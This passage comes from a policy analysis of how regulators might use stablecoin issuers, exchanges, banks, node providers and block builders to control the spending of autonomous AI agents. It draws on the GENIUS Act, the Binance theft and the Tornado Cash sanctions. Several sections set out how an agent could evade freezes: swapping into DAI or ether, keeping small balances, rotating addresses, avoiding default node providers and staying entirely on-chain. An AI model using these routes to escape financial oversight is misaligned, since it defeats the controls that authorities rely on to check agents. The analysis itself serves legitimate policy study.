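Circle was once quicker than Tether to enforce sanctions. When the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of coins, in August 2022, Circle froze the listed addresses almost immediately. Tether declined, saying that no US authority had asked it to. In December 2023 Tether began to freeze any wallet on the US sanctions list, including those of people who had never been its customers. When it froze the first 41 wallets, Bitcoin News quoted a statement in which Tether called the policy a "proactive effort" to work with regulators. No statute had changed in between. A company can drop a policy it adopted voluntarily, which is one reason to prefer a legal duty.

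Issuers take anywhere from under an hour to months to freeze an address after a request. The pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT complained in 2024 that Circle had taken more than four months longer than other large issuers to block addresses linked to North Korean hackers. Tether's freezes have also been delayed because several staff must approve each one, and the first approval is visible on the ledger before the last one takes effect. AMLBot found in 2025 that owners had moved about $78 million out of addresses during this gap since 2017. That is a small fraction of what Tether has frozen, but software that watches the ledger continuously is well placed to exploit the gap.

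Freezes can also affect innocent people. Daodu warns that an innocent holder may lose access after accepting stolen tokens in a private trade. In 2025 a Texas company, Riverstone Consultancy, sued Tether for freezing $44.7 million at the request of Bulgarian police, arguing that the police had bypassed the proper international procedure. In the same year Circle froze about $57.6 million in USDC for a US court hearing a lawsuit over the failed token LIBRA, and the judge released the money within three months. Circle's approach is slower, but a judge reviewed the decision. No one publishes an error rate for either company. The owners of small frozen balances have little reason to pay a lawyer, so the known disputes probably aren't representative of all mistaken freezes.

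### What US law requires

The *Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act* (2025), or GENIUS Act, makes the ability to freeze a condition of issuing stablecoins. It became Public Law 119-27 on 18 July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2025). Section 4(a)(6)(B) allows a US issuer to issue stablecoins only if it "has the technological capability to comply, and will comply," with any lawful order. Section 4(a)(5) treats issuers as financial institutions under money-laundering law and requires them to be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break federal or state law.

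Section 2(16) defines a lawful order. It must:

- come from a court, or from a federal agency acting within its statutory powers, under federal law;
- require the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of its own stablecoins;
- identify the stablecoins or accounts "with reasonable particularity"; and
- be open to review or appeal.

These conditions limit what a regulator could do about AI agents. An order to freeze every unlicensed agent would probably be too vague. An order listing 10,000 addresses might be specific enough, but someone would first have to work out which addresses belong to agents. The regulator would also need a legal ground, such as fraud or sanctions, because the Act creates no new offence that would apply to agents.

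Foreign issuers face a similar condition through the firms that sell their tokens. Section 3(b)(2) bars exchanges and other service providers from offering a foreign stablecoin in the United States unless its issuer can and will comply with lawful orders. Tether, based in El Salvador, must therefore obey US orders if it wants US exchanges to carry USDT. It has also launched a separate token for the US market, USAT, through an American bank. Congress put the duty to freeze on issuers, and the definition of a service provider leaves out validators, developers of blockchain protocols and makers of wallet software whose users keep their own keys.

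An issuer under federal supervision that materially breaks the Act faces a penalty of up to $100,000 a day, and a knowing violation can add another $100,000 a day, for a maximum of $73 million a year. Circle's reserve of $75 billion would earn about $3 billion a year at 4 per cent interest, so the fine alone would do little to deter the company. The regulator's power to stop a company from issuing new tokens is a far more serious threat.

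The Act takes effect 18 months after enactment or 120 days after the main federal regulators issue final rules, whichever comes first, according to the proposed rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which regulates national banks. The OCC finalised that rule in October 2026. Because 120 days from then falls in February, the 18-month date comes first, and both the Act and the rule take effect on 18 January 2027.

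The OCC's final rule, most of which forms a new 12 CFR part 15, covers reserves, redemption, risk management, audits and custody. It does not settle how issuers must freeze tokens. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), the OCC left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury.

The Treasury proposed anti-money-laundering and sanctions rules for stablecoin issuers in April 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* explains that the proposed section 1033.240 of title 31 would extend the duty to freeze to the secondary market, including tokens held by people who have never dealt with the issuer. But the law firm Sidley notes that issuers would not have to monitor secondary-market trading or report suspicious transactions there. A June proposal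 would require identity checks only on an issuer's direct customers. Sanneh's *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026) reports that regulators considered extending the checks to all holders but rejected the idea as unfeasible.

Under these proposals, an issuer would have to freeze an agent's wallet when told to, but would have no duty to find out whether the wallet belonged to an agent or who operated the agent. The authorities would have to investigate that. This division of work is reasonable for a theft of billions, which attracts wide attention, but much worse for thousands of wallets holding a few dollars each.

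The industry's main complaints concern liability. The Crypto Council for Innovation (2026) objected that the proposal contains no safe harbour for an issuer that freezes tokens in good faith but wrongly. The Blockchain Association asked for written guidance on what legal process must come before a lawful order. Both requests are self-interested, but they are relevant to how well the system would work. An issuer that can be sued for a mistaken freeze has a reason to wait for a formal order, but the Binance case shows that a lot can depend on the first hour.

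The Act also makes the number of issuers less important. If banks and technology companies take half of the market from Tether and Circle, the HHI will fall, but every new US issuer will need the same power to freeze. A regulator would have to send its orders to twenty companies instead of two, which is less convenient but still feasible. So for stablecoins, the second premise could hold even if the first failed.

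### Swapping into assets that nobody can freeze

A freeze works only if the money is still in a freezable token when the order arrives. A holder can exchange USDC for ether or DAI on a DeFi exchange within seconds, without an account or an identity check. Many exchange contracts charge 0.05 to 0.3 per cent, so converting $100 costs 5 to 30 cents, plus a network fee that is usually below a cent on a layer-2 network. A person might find the extra steps tedious, but software can carry them out automatically.

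Price swings are a bigger cost. Ether stood at $2,249 on 5 November 2026, according to Basis Desk, after falling almost 8 per cent in a day. By early December it was worth about $1,550. An agent that had moved $1,000 into ether in early November would have had about $690 a month later. Ether can also rise, but an operator who wants to buy data has no reason to gamble the budget on it. Price swings would matter much less to an agent that holds only an hour's spending money, or to one that would otherwise lose everything to a freeze.

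DAI protects against a freeze with less price risk than ether or bitcoin, which makes it the better alternative. However, the sellers that agents deal with mostly ask for USDC, and Airre and Lijour note that early versions of Coinbase's payment protocol could not handle DAI or USDT, although newer specifications can. An agent could hold DAI and convert it to USDC when a payment is due, which would leave little for Circle to freeze at any moment. This works as long as somebody is willing to exchange USDC for DAI. Conversion is ordinarily easy because Sky's own facility swaps the two at par, but if Circle cut the facility off, it would become harder for all holders at once.

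An agent that holds bitcoin on Ethereum or Base, where agents operate, still depends on a custodian, because bitcoin exists on those networks only as a token representing coins that someone else holds. Coinbase issues the leading token on Base and holds the bitcoin behind it. To hold bitcoin without an issuer or custodian, an agent has to use the Bitcoin network, where it can't call the smart contracts that most agent software relies on.

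Past thefts are the best evidence of how these costs weigh against the benefit. Professional thieves know about freezing and have good reason to swap quickly, yet those who robbed Binance lost access to 44 per cent of what they stole. But they had billions to convert, and selling that much takes time and moves the price. An agent with $500 can convert it all in one transaction without anybody noticing. It can also prepare beforehand, whereas a thief starts with whatever the victim held.

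Between 2023 and 2025, the addresses that Tether blacklisted held about $450,000 on average, and those that Circle blacklisted held about $290,000. Issuers have shown that they can freeze balances of this size at a rate of several addresses a day, but not that they can keep up with software that holds a few dollars at a time and opens a new address whenever it loses one. Adding an address to the blacklist is easy, so the bottleneck is identifying it and obtaining an order.

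A regulator that knew an agent's address could therefore make it hard for the agent to build up or keep a large sum in dollars. This is useful because an agent would probably need large sums to rent a data centre's worth of computing or hire many people. The power to stop small purchases is much weaker, because it depends on agents choosing USDC for convenience, and they may stop once frequent freezes make it inconvenient.

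## Exchanges, bank links and access services

An issuer ordered to freeze an address usually doesn't know whose address it is. The exchange that sold the tokens often does, because it asked for the customer's name before taking their money. If an AI agent's money came through an exchange, that exchange can therefore link the wallet to the agent's operator.

### From a bank account to a wallet

Suppose Bob wants $1,000 of USDC. He opens an account at an exchange such as Coinbase and gives his name, date of birth, address and an identity number, often with a photograph of his passport. The exchange compares these with official records and sanctions lists. Banks have long had to make these know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and most large economies now require exchanges to make them too.

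Bob then sends $1,000 from his bank to the exchange's bank account. The exchange credits him in its own books and updates them when he buys USDC, but neither step is recorded on-chain. When he withdraws, the exchange signs a transaction that moves 1,000 USDC from a wallet holding many customers' coins to Bob's own address. The public ledger shows a payment from the exchange to an unnamed address, and the exchange's records link that address to Bob. To cash out, he sends the tokens back, sells them and asks for a bank transfer.

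The travel rule also requires firms to send details of the sender and recipient with a transfer. If Bob sends coins from Coinbase to Alice's account at Kraken, Coinbase must give Kraken both names, both account numbers or wallet addresses, and further information that identifies Bob. The firms exchange these details privately because anyone can read the blockchain. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended the rule to crypto in 2019 and suggests a threshold of $1,000. The United States applies it to transfers of $3,000 or more, and the European Union has applied it to every transfer since the end of 2024. By mid-2025, 99 jurisdictions had passed or were passing laws to implement the rule.

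Neither duty covers a payment between two people who hold their own keys, because no firm handles the payment and collects their details. An EU exchange must check whether its customer controls a private wallet before sending more than €1,000 to it, but the customer can then send the money anywhere. KYC also identifies whoever opened the account, who may not be the person running the agent. Investigators can trace payments on the ledger from an agent's wallet back to an exchange and ask for the account holder's name. This works well if the operator funded the wallet directly, but poorly if the agent earned its money from strangers or somebody opened the account with false papers.

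### Trading, deposits and bank money

Binance is the largest exchange by trading volume, with estimates of its share of spot trading (buying and selling coins for immediate delivery) ranging from 27 to 43 per cent. CoinDesk Data's *Exchange Review July 2026* (2026) gives 26.9 per cent for that month. The data site CoinGecko put the share at 39.2 per cent for 2025, according to AlexaBlockchain, but counted only the ten largest exchanges. The research firm TokenInsight estimated about 43 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, according to CoinMarketCap's *Crypto Spot Trading Volumes Jump 31% in Q3*.

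Whether the market counts as highly concentrated depends on the source. In CoinGecko's figures, Binance's nine rivals have between 5.5 and 8.1 per cent each, which gives an HHI of about 1,950, just above the US threshold of 1,800. With Binance at 26.9 per cent and no rival above 10, the HHI could not exceed about 1,450. CoinMarketCap's *CMC Monthly Exchange Report June* has a higher figure, about 2,180 for June 2026, with more than five sixths of volume on five exchanges. But 84 per cent of that volume is in derivatives, which are mostly bets on prices, so it is weak evidence of who could stop an agent from turning dollars into tokens.

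Binance's lead has also shrunk. It handled 77 per cent of the world's spot bitcoin trading at its peak, after its rival FTX collapsed in 2022, but 27 per cent by February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Binance’s Grip on Crypto Loosens as Market Crash Rattles Faith* (2026). Its share across all tokens fell from 52 to 32 per cent. Part of the peak was artificial, because Binance charged no fees on most bitcoin trades from July 2022 to March 2023, and free trading encourages people to trade far more.

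Free trading also makes it cheap to trade with oneself. In a wash trade, one party is both buyer and seller, so volume goes up although nothing changes hands. Exchanges benefit because higher reported volume improves their ranking, which attracts customers. The asset manager Bitwise told the SEC in 2019 that about 95 per cent of reported bitcoin volume was fake or had no economic purpose. Reporting has probably improved since then, but WuBlockchain still warns in its *2025 CEX Annual Report* that its figures "may involve significant wash trading or bot activity". Fake volume can make an exchange's market share look larger or smaller than it is. If Binance's 40 units of reported volume are all real but half of its rivals' 60 units are fake, Binance's true share is 57 per cent rather than 40.

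Customers' deposits are harder to fake than trading volume, and ranking exchanges by deposits gives a different order. Binance's customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion in early November 2026. The company said this was about 3 per cent of the assets on its platform, which implies a total of roughly $160 billion. Coinbase reported $516 billion in September 2025, much of it held for investment funds. Bitcoin's price fell by about a third between those dates, but Coinbase probably still held about twice as much as Binance, despite having less than 2 per cent of the trading in CoinMarketCap's June figures. A regulator looking for companies that could refuse to release coins would start with Coinbase, which is also under US supervision.

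For on-ramps and off-ramps, an exchange's share of trading against bank money matters most, and global totals don't show it. Most trading on Binance is between tokens, with USDT used in place of dollars. South Korea's exchanges trade mainly against the won, and in the first half of 2025 Upbit had about 72 per cent of the country's trading and Bithumb about 26 per cent. That gives an HHI of about 5,800, higher than for stablecoins or block building. Yet Upbit had only 0.6 per cent of the volume in CoinMarketCap's table. Each currency is largely a separate market with its own gatekeepers, and a government has most influence over the gatekeepers that handle its own currency.

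DeFi exchanges let users swap one token for another without going through any of these firms, but a smart contract can't receive a bank transfer. These exchanges handled $176 billion in July 2026, about a fifth of all spot trading, according to CoinDesk Data.

### The banks behind the exchanges

An exchange needs a bank to accept payments from bank accounts. In early 2023 many of the largest US crypto firms used Silvergate, in California, or Signature, in New York. Both ran internal networks that let exchanges and trading firms pay each other dollars at any hour, while ordinary bank wires stopped at night and weekends. Silvergate's network carried $117 billion in the last quarter of 2022.

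FTX's collapse started a run on Silvergate, whose crypto customers withdrew about two thirds of their deposits that quarter. On 8 March 2023, Silvergate announced that it would close. Four days later, New York's regulator closed Signature after a run there too. The bank that bought most of Signature's business did not take on about $4 billion of deposits from crypto firms.

None of the largest exchanges stopped operating. They moved to other banks within days or weeks, though these banks did not at first offer an equivalent network. The data firm Kaiko found that trading against the dollar became thinner on US exchanges. Losing the two main banks therefore made on-ramps more expensive to use but did not close them.

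This is only a partial test of what regulators could do, because other banks were free to take the business. Barney Frank, a former congressman on Signature's board, said regulators had closed the bank to send a message against crypto. The regulator denied this and said it had lost confidence in the bank's management. Even if Frank was right, nobody had told every bank to refuse the business.

South Korea came closer to doing that. From September 2021, an exchange could offer trading in won only if a bank agreed to provide the exchange's customers with accounts in their verified names. Only four exchanges qualified at first, and dozens of others closed or gave up trading in won. Banks were reluctant to take on small exchanges because they would share the blame for any money laundering. The rule gave the government control over access to the won. It is also a large part of why Upbit and Bithumb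 dominate, and regulators can now use that concentration.

Binance's experience shows the limits of pressure through banks. From February 2023 Signature refused to handle transfers of less than $100,000 for Binance's customers, and Binance suspended all dollar bank transfers, saying that only 0.01 per cent of its monthly users relied on them. It remained the world's largest exchange because customers could deposit stablecoins bought elsewhere.

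### Websites and node providers

Most people use a DeFi exchange through a website, which displays prices and drafts a transaction for the user's wallet to sign. The exchange's smart contract accepts valid transactions from any source, but few people know how to write one without the site. In August 2022 attackers hijacked the website of Curve, a large DeFi exchange, and stole about $570,000 from visitors, even though its smart contracts were sound. Binance froze or recovered most of the money, according to Blockworks' *Binance Recovers Majority Funds Stolen in Curve Finance Hack*.

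The wallet also needs a node to read balances and pass signed transactions to the network, but few users run their own. MetaMask, one of the most popular wallets, sends these requests by default to Infura, which has the same owner. Many applications use a competitor, Alchemy. Exchanges have depended on such providers too. Binance suspended ether withdrawals when a software fault disrupted Infura in November 2020.

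On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of coins, and its website went offline the same day. The node providers Infura and Alchemy stopped relaying requests to its contracts, so MetaMask users with the default settings got an error. The main contracts kept working because their developers had given up the power to change them, and anyone who reached them through another node could still deposit and withdraw.

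Deposits to Tornado Cash fell by 68 per cent in the next 30 days, according to the analytics firm Chainalysis. Blocking by website and node providers doesn't explain the whole fall, since the sanctions also made it illegal for Americans to use the service. About a third of deposits continued, which shows that determined users got through. Websites also blocked the wrong people. After a prankster sent small amounts of ether from Tornado Cash to hundreds of well-known wallets, the website of the lending program Aave shut out some of their owners.

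Software agents can get around this kind of blocking more easily than people can. An agent doesn't need a website, and its developer can change node providers by editing a setting, or run a node on an ordinary computer with a large disk. Regulators could still use node providers to constrain operators who never notice which provider they use, but an operator who expects to be blocked can easily avoid those providers.

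### Six billion dollars from one exchange

The theft from Binance in October 2026 shows the risk of one firm holding so many people's coins. Thieves emptied its internet-connected wallets on ten blockchains, taking most of the money in about 20 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Binance puts the loss at $6.34 billion, and the FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor.

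Customers whose coins were untouched also lost access to them when Binance, which has more than 335 million users, froze withdrawals for over two days, according to AsiaOne's *Binance clients pull $6b after hack as crypto world studies fallout* (2026). Some traders who had borrowed to increase their bets could not deposit more collateral, so Binance closed their positions at a loss. There had been a warning a year earlier, when technical faults during a market crash led Binance to offer around $600 million in compensation, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

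Binance (2026) promised to absorb the loss and drew on its corporate treasury, an emergency fund for users and part of an insurance fund for derivatives. It had replaced all the stolen assets by 13 November. Brooks (2026) reports in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* that the emergency fund now holds about $500 million, half its target, and that Binance has given no timetable for refilling it. No deposit insurance backed the promise, and most exchanges could not have covered a $6 billion loss. FTX's customers waited more than two years for their first repayments.

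Most customers stayed after the largest crypto theft on record, with a net withdrawal of only 3 per cent in the first days. This suggests that even a severe failure may not break up a dominant exchange if the firm can cover the losses. That supports the first premise, though figures from a few days in November can't show where customers will be in a year.

The thieves needed other firms' services to use what they had stolen. Issuers froze most of the stablecoins. Aave froze the markets that the thieves had used to borrow ether, and Coinbase blocked transactions involving the compromised wallets. The thieves did swap about 325 million USDT before it could be frozen, but they received ether worth only $285 million. They therefore paid about 12 per cent to get out of a token that its issuer could freeze, far more than a small trade would cost.

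Freezing the money did not by itself return it to Binance. AP's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026), the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) and Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) give the position in November:

| Stage | Amount | Share of the loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, seized or returned with US help | Over $2.9 billion | 46% | Justice Department |
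| US court permission to seize or restrain | Over $1.2 billion | 19% | AP |
| US forfeiture action | Over $1.1 billion | 17% | Justice Department |
| Reported as recovered, unconfirmed by Binance | About $32 million | 0.5% | Radar Digital |

Even the $32 million is locked in a wallet, and only a vote by Arbitrum's token holders can release it. Binance has not said how much it has received back.

About $2.35 billion was still at addresses linked to the theft on 20 November, mainly in ether and bitcoin. The thieves had passed another $149 million in bitcoin through services that combine many people's payments to obscure their origin. Elliptic found few signs that they had turned any of the stolen funds into bank money. This fits the view that off-ramps are chokepoints, but the evidence covers only three weeks. A researcher quoted in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*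 (Greig, 2026) says TraderTraitor usually sells stolen coins straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then have to deal with the exchanges, but they can wait before doing so.

On 18 November Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi. The order covers an updatable list of about 26,000 addresses, so at least one court accepts that an order can name this many wallets and add others as investigators find them. The order can't itself move any bitcoin, but an exchange that knowingly cashes out coins from a listed address risks breaching it.

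### Spending stablecoins without cashing out

Controls at off-ramps cannot constrain anyone who never needs bank money. If agents can buy data, computing and labour with stablecoins, they can earn and spend on-chain indefinitely, and Denton's claim that an agent must eventually use a ramp is no longer true.

So far this applies to a small part of the economy. McKinsey and the data firm Artemis estimated stablecoin payments at about $390 billion in 2025, excluding trading and transfers between a firm's own wallets. That was around 0.02 per cent of all payments worldwide, though it had more than doubled in a year. An agent can already buy many digital services with stablecoins, but it would have much more trouble paying for a building or its electricity.

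If an agent pays Alice in USDC, she will probably still need bank money for rent and taxes, so she has to cash out even if the agent doesn't. PYMNTS's *Stablecoins May Need Banks More Than They Admit* (2026) argues that banks, payment processors and custodians may profit more from stablecoins than the issuers do, because they make the tokens usable in regulated payments. A regulator could require those firms to make sellers screen their customers, much as card networks impose rules on shops.

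This becomes less effective as sellers pay their own suppliers in stablecoins. If sellers spend on-chain a fraction q of what they receive and cash out the rest, each dollar supports an average of 1 ÷ (1 − q) payments before it is cashed out. At 10 per cent that is 1.1 payments, so almost every payment is followed by a withdrawal through a firm that checks identity. At 90 per cent it is ten, and the person who finally cashes out may be nine steps away from the agent and know nothing about it, so refusing them would punish a bystander.

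The issuer could freeze the tokens at any of those steps, so an economy that runs on USDC would still have a gatekeeper. But as spending moves on-chain, regulators would less often know who is behind a payment.

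## When concentration gives a regulator leverage

A regulator can't use a concentration index such as the HHI to identify which firms are worth giving orders to. If a builder with 99 per cent of Ethereum's blocks refused a payment, it would still go through after about 20 minutes on average. The issuer of a stablecoin with 1 per cent of the market could permanently stop any payment in that coin, yet its share would add only one point to its market's HHI, compared with 9,801 for the builder's.

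### Five conditions for leverage

A gatekeeper gives a regulator leverage over a transaction if five conditions hold:

1. The regulator can identify the gatekeeper. Circle and Coinbase are named companies, but the voters who control many DeFi programs are known only by their addresses.
2. The law reaches the gatekeeper. It needs staff, assets or customers within the regulator's jurisdiction, and a statute has to cover what it does.
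3. The gatekeeper is technically able to refuse. The USDC contract has a blacklist and the DAI contract does not.
4. The user cannot cheaply go around the gatekeeper. What counts as cheap depends on the size of the payment, as with the 31-cent route around Base's sequencer.
5. The refusal has a cost that the regulator will accept. Freezing Sky's USDC to reach one holder of DAI, for example, would hurt all the others.

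The main gatekeepers meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Gatekeeper | Identifiable | Within reach of US law | Able to refuse | Costly to bypass | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Only for money still in its token | Usually small |
| Exchange that sells tokens for dollars | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for anyone who needs dollars | Usually small |
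| Coinbase, as Base's sequencer | Yes | Yes | Yes | For small payments | Usually small |
| Ethereum's three main builders | Mostly | Unclear | Yes | No | Small |
| Websites and node providers | Yes | Often | Yes | For novices, but not for software | Sometimes large |
| Contract that nobody can change | Nobody to identify | No | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Block building has an HHI of about 3,700, but builders fail the fourth condition because when a builder refuses a payment, someone else can include it in a later block.

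### One refusal or many

Some payments must pass through several gatekeepers in turn, and any one of them can stop the payment. For example, an agent that pays in USDC from a wallet held by Coinbase needs Coinbase to sign and the USDC contract to accept the transfer. Other gatekeepers, such as block builders, offer the same service as each other, so a payment fails only if they all refuse it.

Suppose a regulator has an 80 per cent chance of getting each of three firms to comply, independently of the others. If any one of them can stop the payment, the regulator's chance of success is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99 per cent. If all three must refuse the payment to stop it, the chance is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. Adding a fourth such firm raises the first probability and lowers the second.

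On Ethereum, partial refusal has a measurable effect. Suppose a share c of blocks excludes a payment. The payment waits 12 seconds for the next block, and with probability c it has to start again. Counting from the previous block, the average wait W is:

W = 12 + cW, so W = 12 ÷ (1 − c) seconds

The chance that the payment is still waiting after n blocks is cⁿ, which gives the last column here:

| Share of blocks that exclude the payment | Average wait | Time by which 99 per cent of such payments succeed |
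|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 50% | 24 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 80% | 1 minute | About 4 minutes |
| 99% | 20 minutes | About an hour and a half |
| 99.9% | 3 hours 20 minutes | About 15 hours |

Ethereum has 7,200 slots a day, so delaying a payment by a full day on average would require all but one in 7,200 blocks to exclude it.

How much a delay matters depends on the transaction. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) gives two examples: a bid that arrives after an auction ends, and an order to sell when a price falls, which loses money with every block it misses. A minute's delay could therefore ruin an agent that trades, but would barely affect one that pays a monthly bill for computing.

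If validators with most of the stake also reject other validators' blocks that contain the payment, they keep it out permanently and the formula no longer applies. *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, 2026) studies a coalition that ignores other validators' blocks to take their rewards. In its model, the largest validators can earn less by joining than by following the rules if the coalition is big enough to be noticed, because the coin's price would then fall. The model doesn't cover sanctions, but a validator ordered to reject others' blocks would have the same reason to resist, which it would have to weigh against the penalty for disobeying.

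Networks that only approved participants can join are easier to control. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) reports that only approved builders may bid on BNB Smart Chain, and that they routinely drop valid transactions that would reduce their profit. The study doesn't show these builders enforcing sanctions, but whoever approves them could in principle make enforcement a condition of approval.

### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

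Tornado Cash is the best test so far of what happens when a government acts against a program that nobody controls. It is a mixer, a service that obscures where coins came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH, into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws 1 ETH to a new address by proving cryptographically that they know the code for an earlier deposit, without revealing which one. If the pool holds 1,000 deposits from different people, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing the right deposit.

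On 8 August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs sanctions, blacklisted Tornado Cash. It said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, and cited North Korean hackers in particular. The listing covered the website and 37 smart contracts. At least 20 of the contracts, including the pools, had been unchangeable since 2020 or earlier.

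The mixer also had lawful users. One of the six people who sued the Treasury had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort, fearing that Russian hackers would trace the gift. Nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had links to laundering, according to the appeals court that heard their case. Most of the money therefore had no known link, and restricting mixers can harm lawful users, which is the kind of harm the fifth condition concerns.

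### Filtering by relays and builders

The pools could not refuse anyone, so any blocking on Ethereum had to come from the firms that assemble and pass on blocks. When relays started in September 2022, Flashbots ran the largest, which filtered out transactions involving the listed addresses. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that filtering relays at first handled more than 80 per cent of the blocks that came through relays. According to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*, they handled about 80 per cent of all blocks in November 2022. Validators then moved to new relays that did not filter, and that share fell to 27 per cent while the sanctions were still in force.

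If 80 per cent of blocks exclude a sanctioned payment, it should take a minute on average. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) found a shorter delay in practice, with a median wait of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions against 8.87 seconds for ordinary ones. That six-second difference is roughly what one would expect if half of the blocks had excluded sanctioned transactions. The delay was probably shorter partly because filtering was imperfect. Every relay that promised to filter let some sanctioned transactions through, and after OFAC added addresses on 8 November 2022, Flashbots took two days to update its list.

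Some relays still filter out blocks that contain other addresses on the sanctions list. In a 24-hour snapshot from 2026, MEV Watch, a site that campaigns against filtering, attributed 38.7 per cent of relay deliveries to three of these relays. That share can't be used as c in the formula, because several relays often deliver the same block (there were 15,287 deliveries for 6,485 blocks), and a block without a listed address can pass through relays of both kinds. A validator connected to both kinds can still receive a block with a listed address through the relays that don't filter. Filtering by relays therefore probably excludes a listed address from well under 38.7 per cent of blocks, although filtering by builders would add to the total.

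Several large block builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions after a district court upheld the sanctions against it in August 2023. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, followed 12 large builders that produced about 79 per cent of blocks. The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions had generally risen after the sanctions were imposed. After the ruling, two builders produced more than half of the blocks that still contained them. Before the ruling it was unclear whether the sanctions applied to builders, so the firms that stopped were apparently responding to legal clarity rather than to the sanctions themselves.

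Validators behaved more consistently. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's blog, reports that the two largest, with about 40 per cent of blocks, accepted Tornado Cash transactions throughout. From August 2023, Titan built nearly all of their blocks containing such transactions. Other large validators never accepted a block containing one, which they could do by avoiding builders known to include them.

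Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile because it depends on so few firms. The formula suggests it is less fragile than that, because halving the share of blocks open to a payment only doubles its wait. If 20 per cent of blocks were open and half of those closed, the average wait would go from one minute to two. Losing Titan would make Tornado Cash slower to use, but the mixer would become unusable only if almost everyone else also refused its transactions.

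They also argue that money did not motivate the firms that kept including these transactions, since blocks containing them paid validators 15 to 23 per cent less. This doesn't follow, because validators usually take the highest bid available in their slot, and these blocks may have won in slots when there was little to earn. A validator can accept the best bid without checking what is in the block, so including these transactions doesn't require conviction.

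### The appeal, the delisting and the prosecutions

The six users won on appeal on 26 November 2024, when the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the unchangeable contracts were not "property", the only thing the sanctions statute allows the Treasury to block. The court reasoned that property can be owned and that an owner can exclude others. Nobody could exclude anyone from these pools, and the North Koreans could still withdraw their money. The third condition failed because the developers could not refuse users, and under the court's reasoning this was also a reason the second failed.

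The ruling is narrow. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* (Levin, McDonald and colleagues) points out that the ruling doesn't clearly extend to contracts that somebody can change, and that the court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list. Circle can change the USDC contract, for example, so the court's reasoning gives Circle no protection. Congress could also amend the statute, as the judges suggested.

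OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* reports that the Treasury then argued the case was moot because the users had received all they had asked for. The users replied that the Treasury could not avoid a judgment by removing the listing. The district court agreed with the users the following month and barred the Treasury from enforcing the listing.

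The cases against the developers have outlasted the sanctions:

- Roman Storm was on trial in New York in 2025. In August a jury convicted him of a money-transmitting offence but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that his retrial on those two charges will begin on 26 April 2027 and that the judge had not yet decided his request for an acquittal. The two charges carry up to 40 years in prison.
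- Alexey Pertsev received 64 months from a Dutch court in May 2024 for helping to launder $1.2 billion, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction*. He left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), from a group that supports him, says that the court has set no date and that a hearing is hoped for in 2027.
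- Roman Semenov faces US charges similar to Storm's. He remained under personal sanctions when OFAC (2025) announced the delisting.

Prosecutors can charge a developer even when the code can't be sanctioned, but a conviction doesn't restore the developer's power to stop a payment. It affects payments indirectly, by influencing what other developers decide to build.

### How far use fell, and whether it recovered

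Three studies of public ledger data found that the sanctions caused a sharp fall in use, but their findings differ on what followed. Brownworth and colleagues cover Ethereum. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, October 2025) compares Ethereum with BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. The data firm Bitquery examined all 293,472 deposits into the mixer's 19 Ethereum pools.

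| Study | Data end | Fall after the sanctions | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownworth and colleagues | December 2023 | 72% fewer transactions a week | Few transactions, but balances recover in all pools except the largest |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | June 2025 | Over 90% on each of three chains | No recovery, even after delisting |
| Bitquery | 2026 | About 90% of deposits within two months | Record deposits after delisting, from a third fewer depositors |

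Much of the gap between 72 and 90 per cent comes from the studies' different pre-sanctions averages, since both find a few hundred deposits a week afterwards. Cristodaro and colleagues write that Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions. At that rate the pools would have taken in about half a million deposits between January 2020 and August 2022, but the study's own table lists only about 202,000 up to June 2025, so the weekly figure must be closer to a peak than to an average. The New York Fed's average of 1,184 a week fits the total much better.

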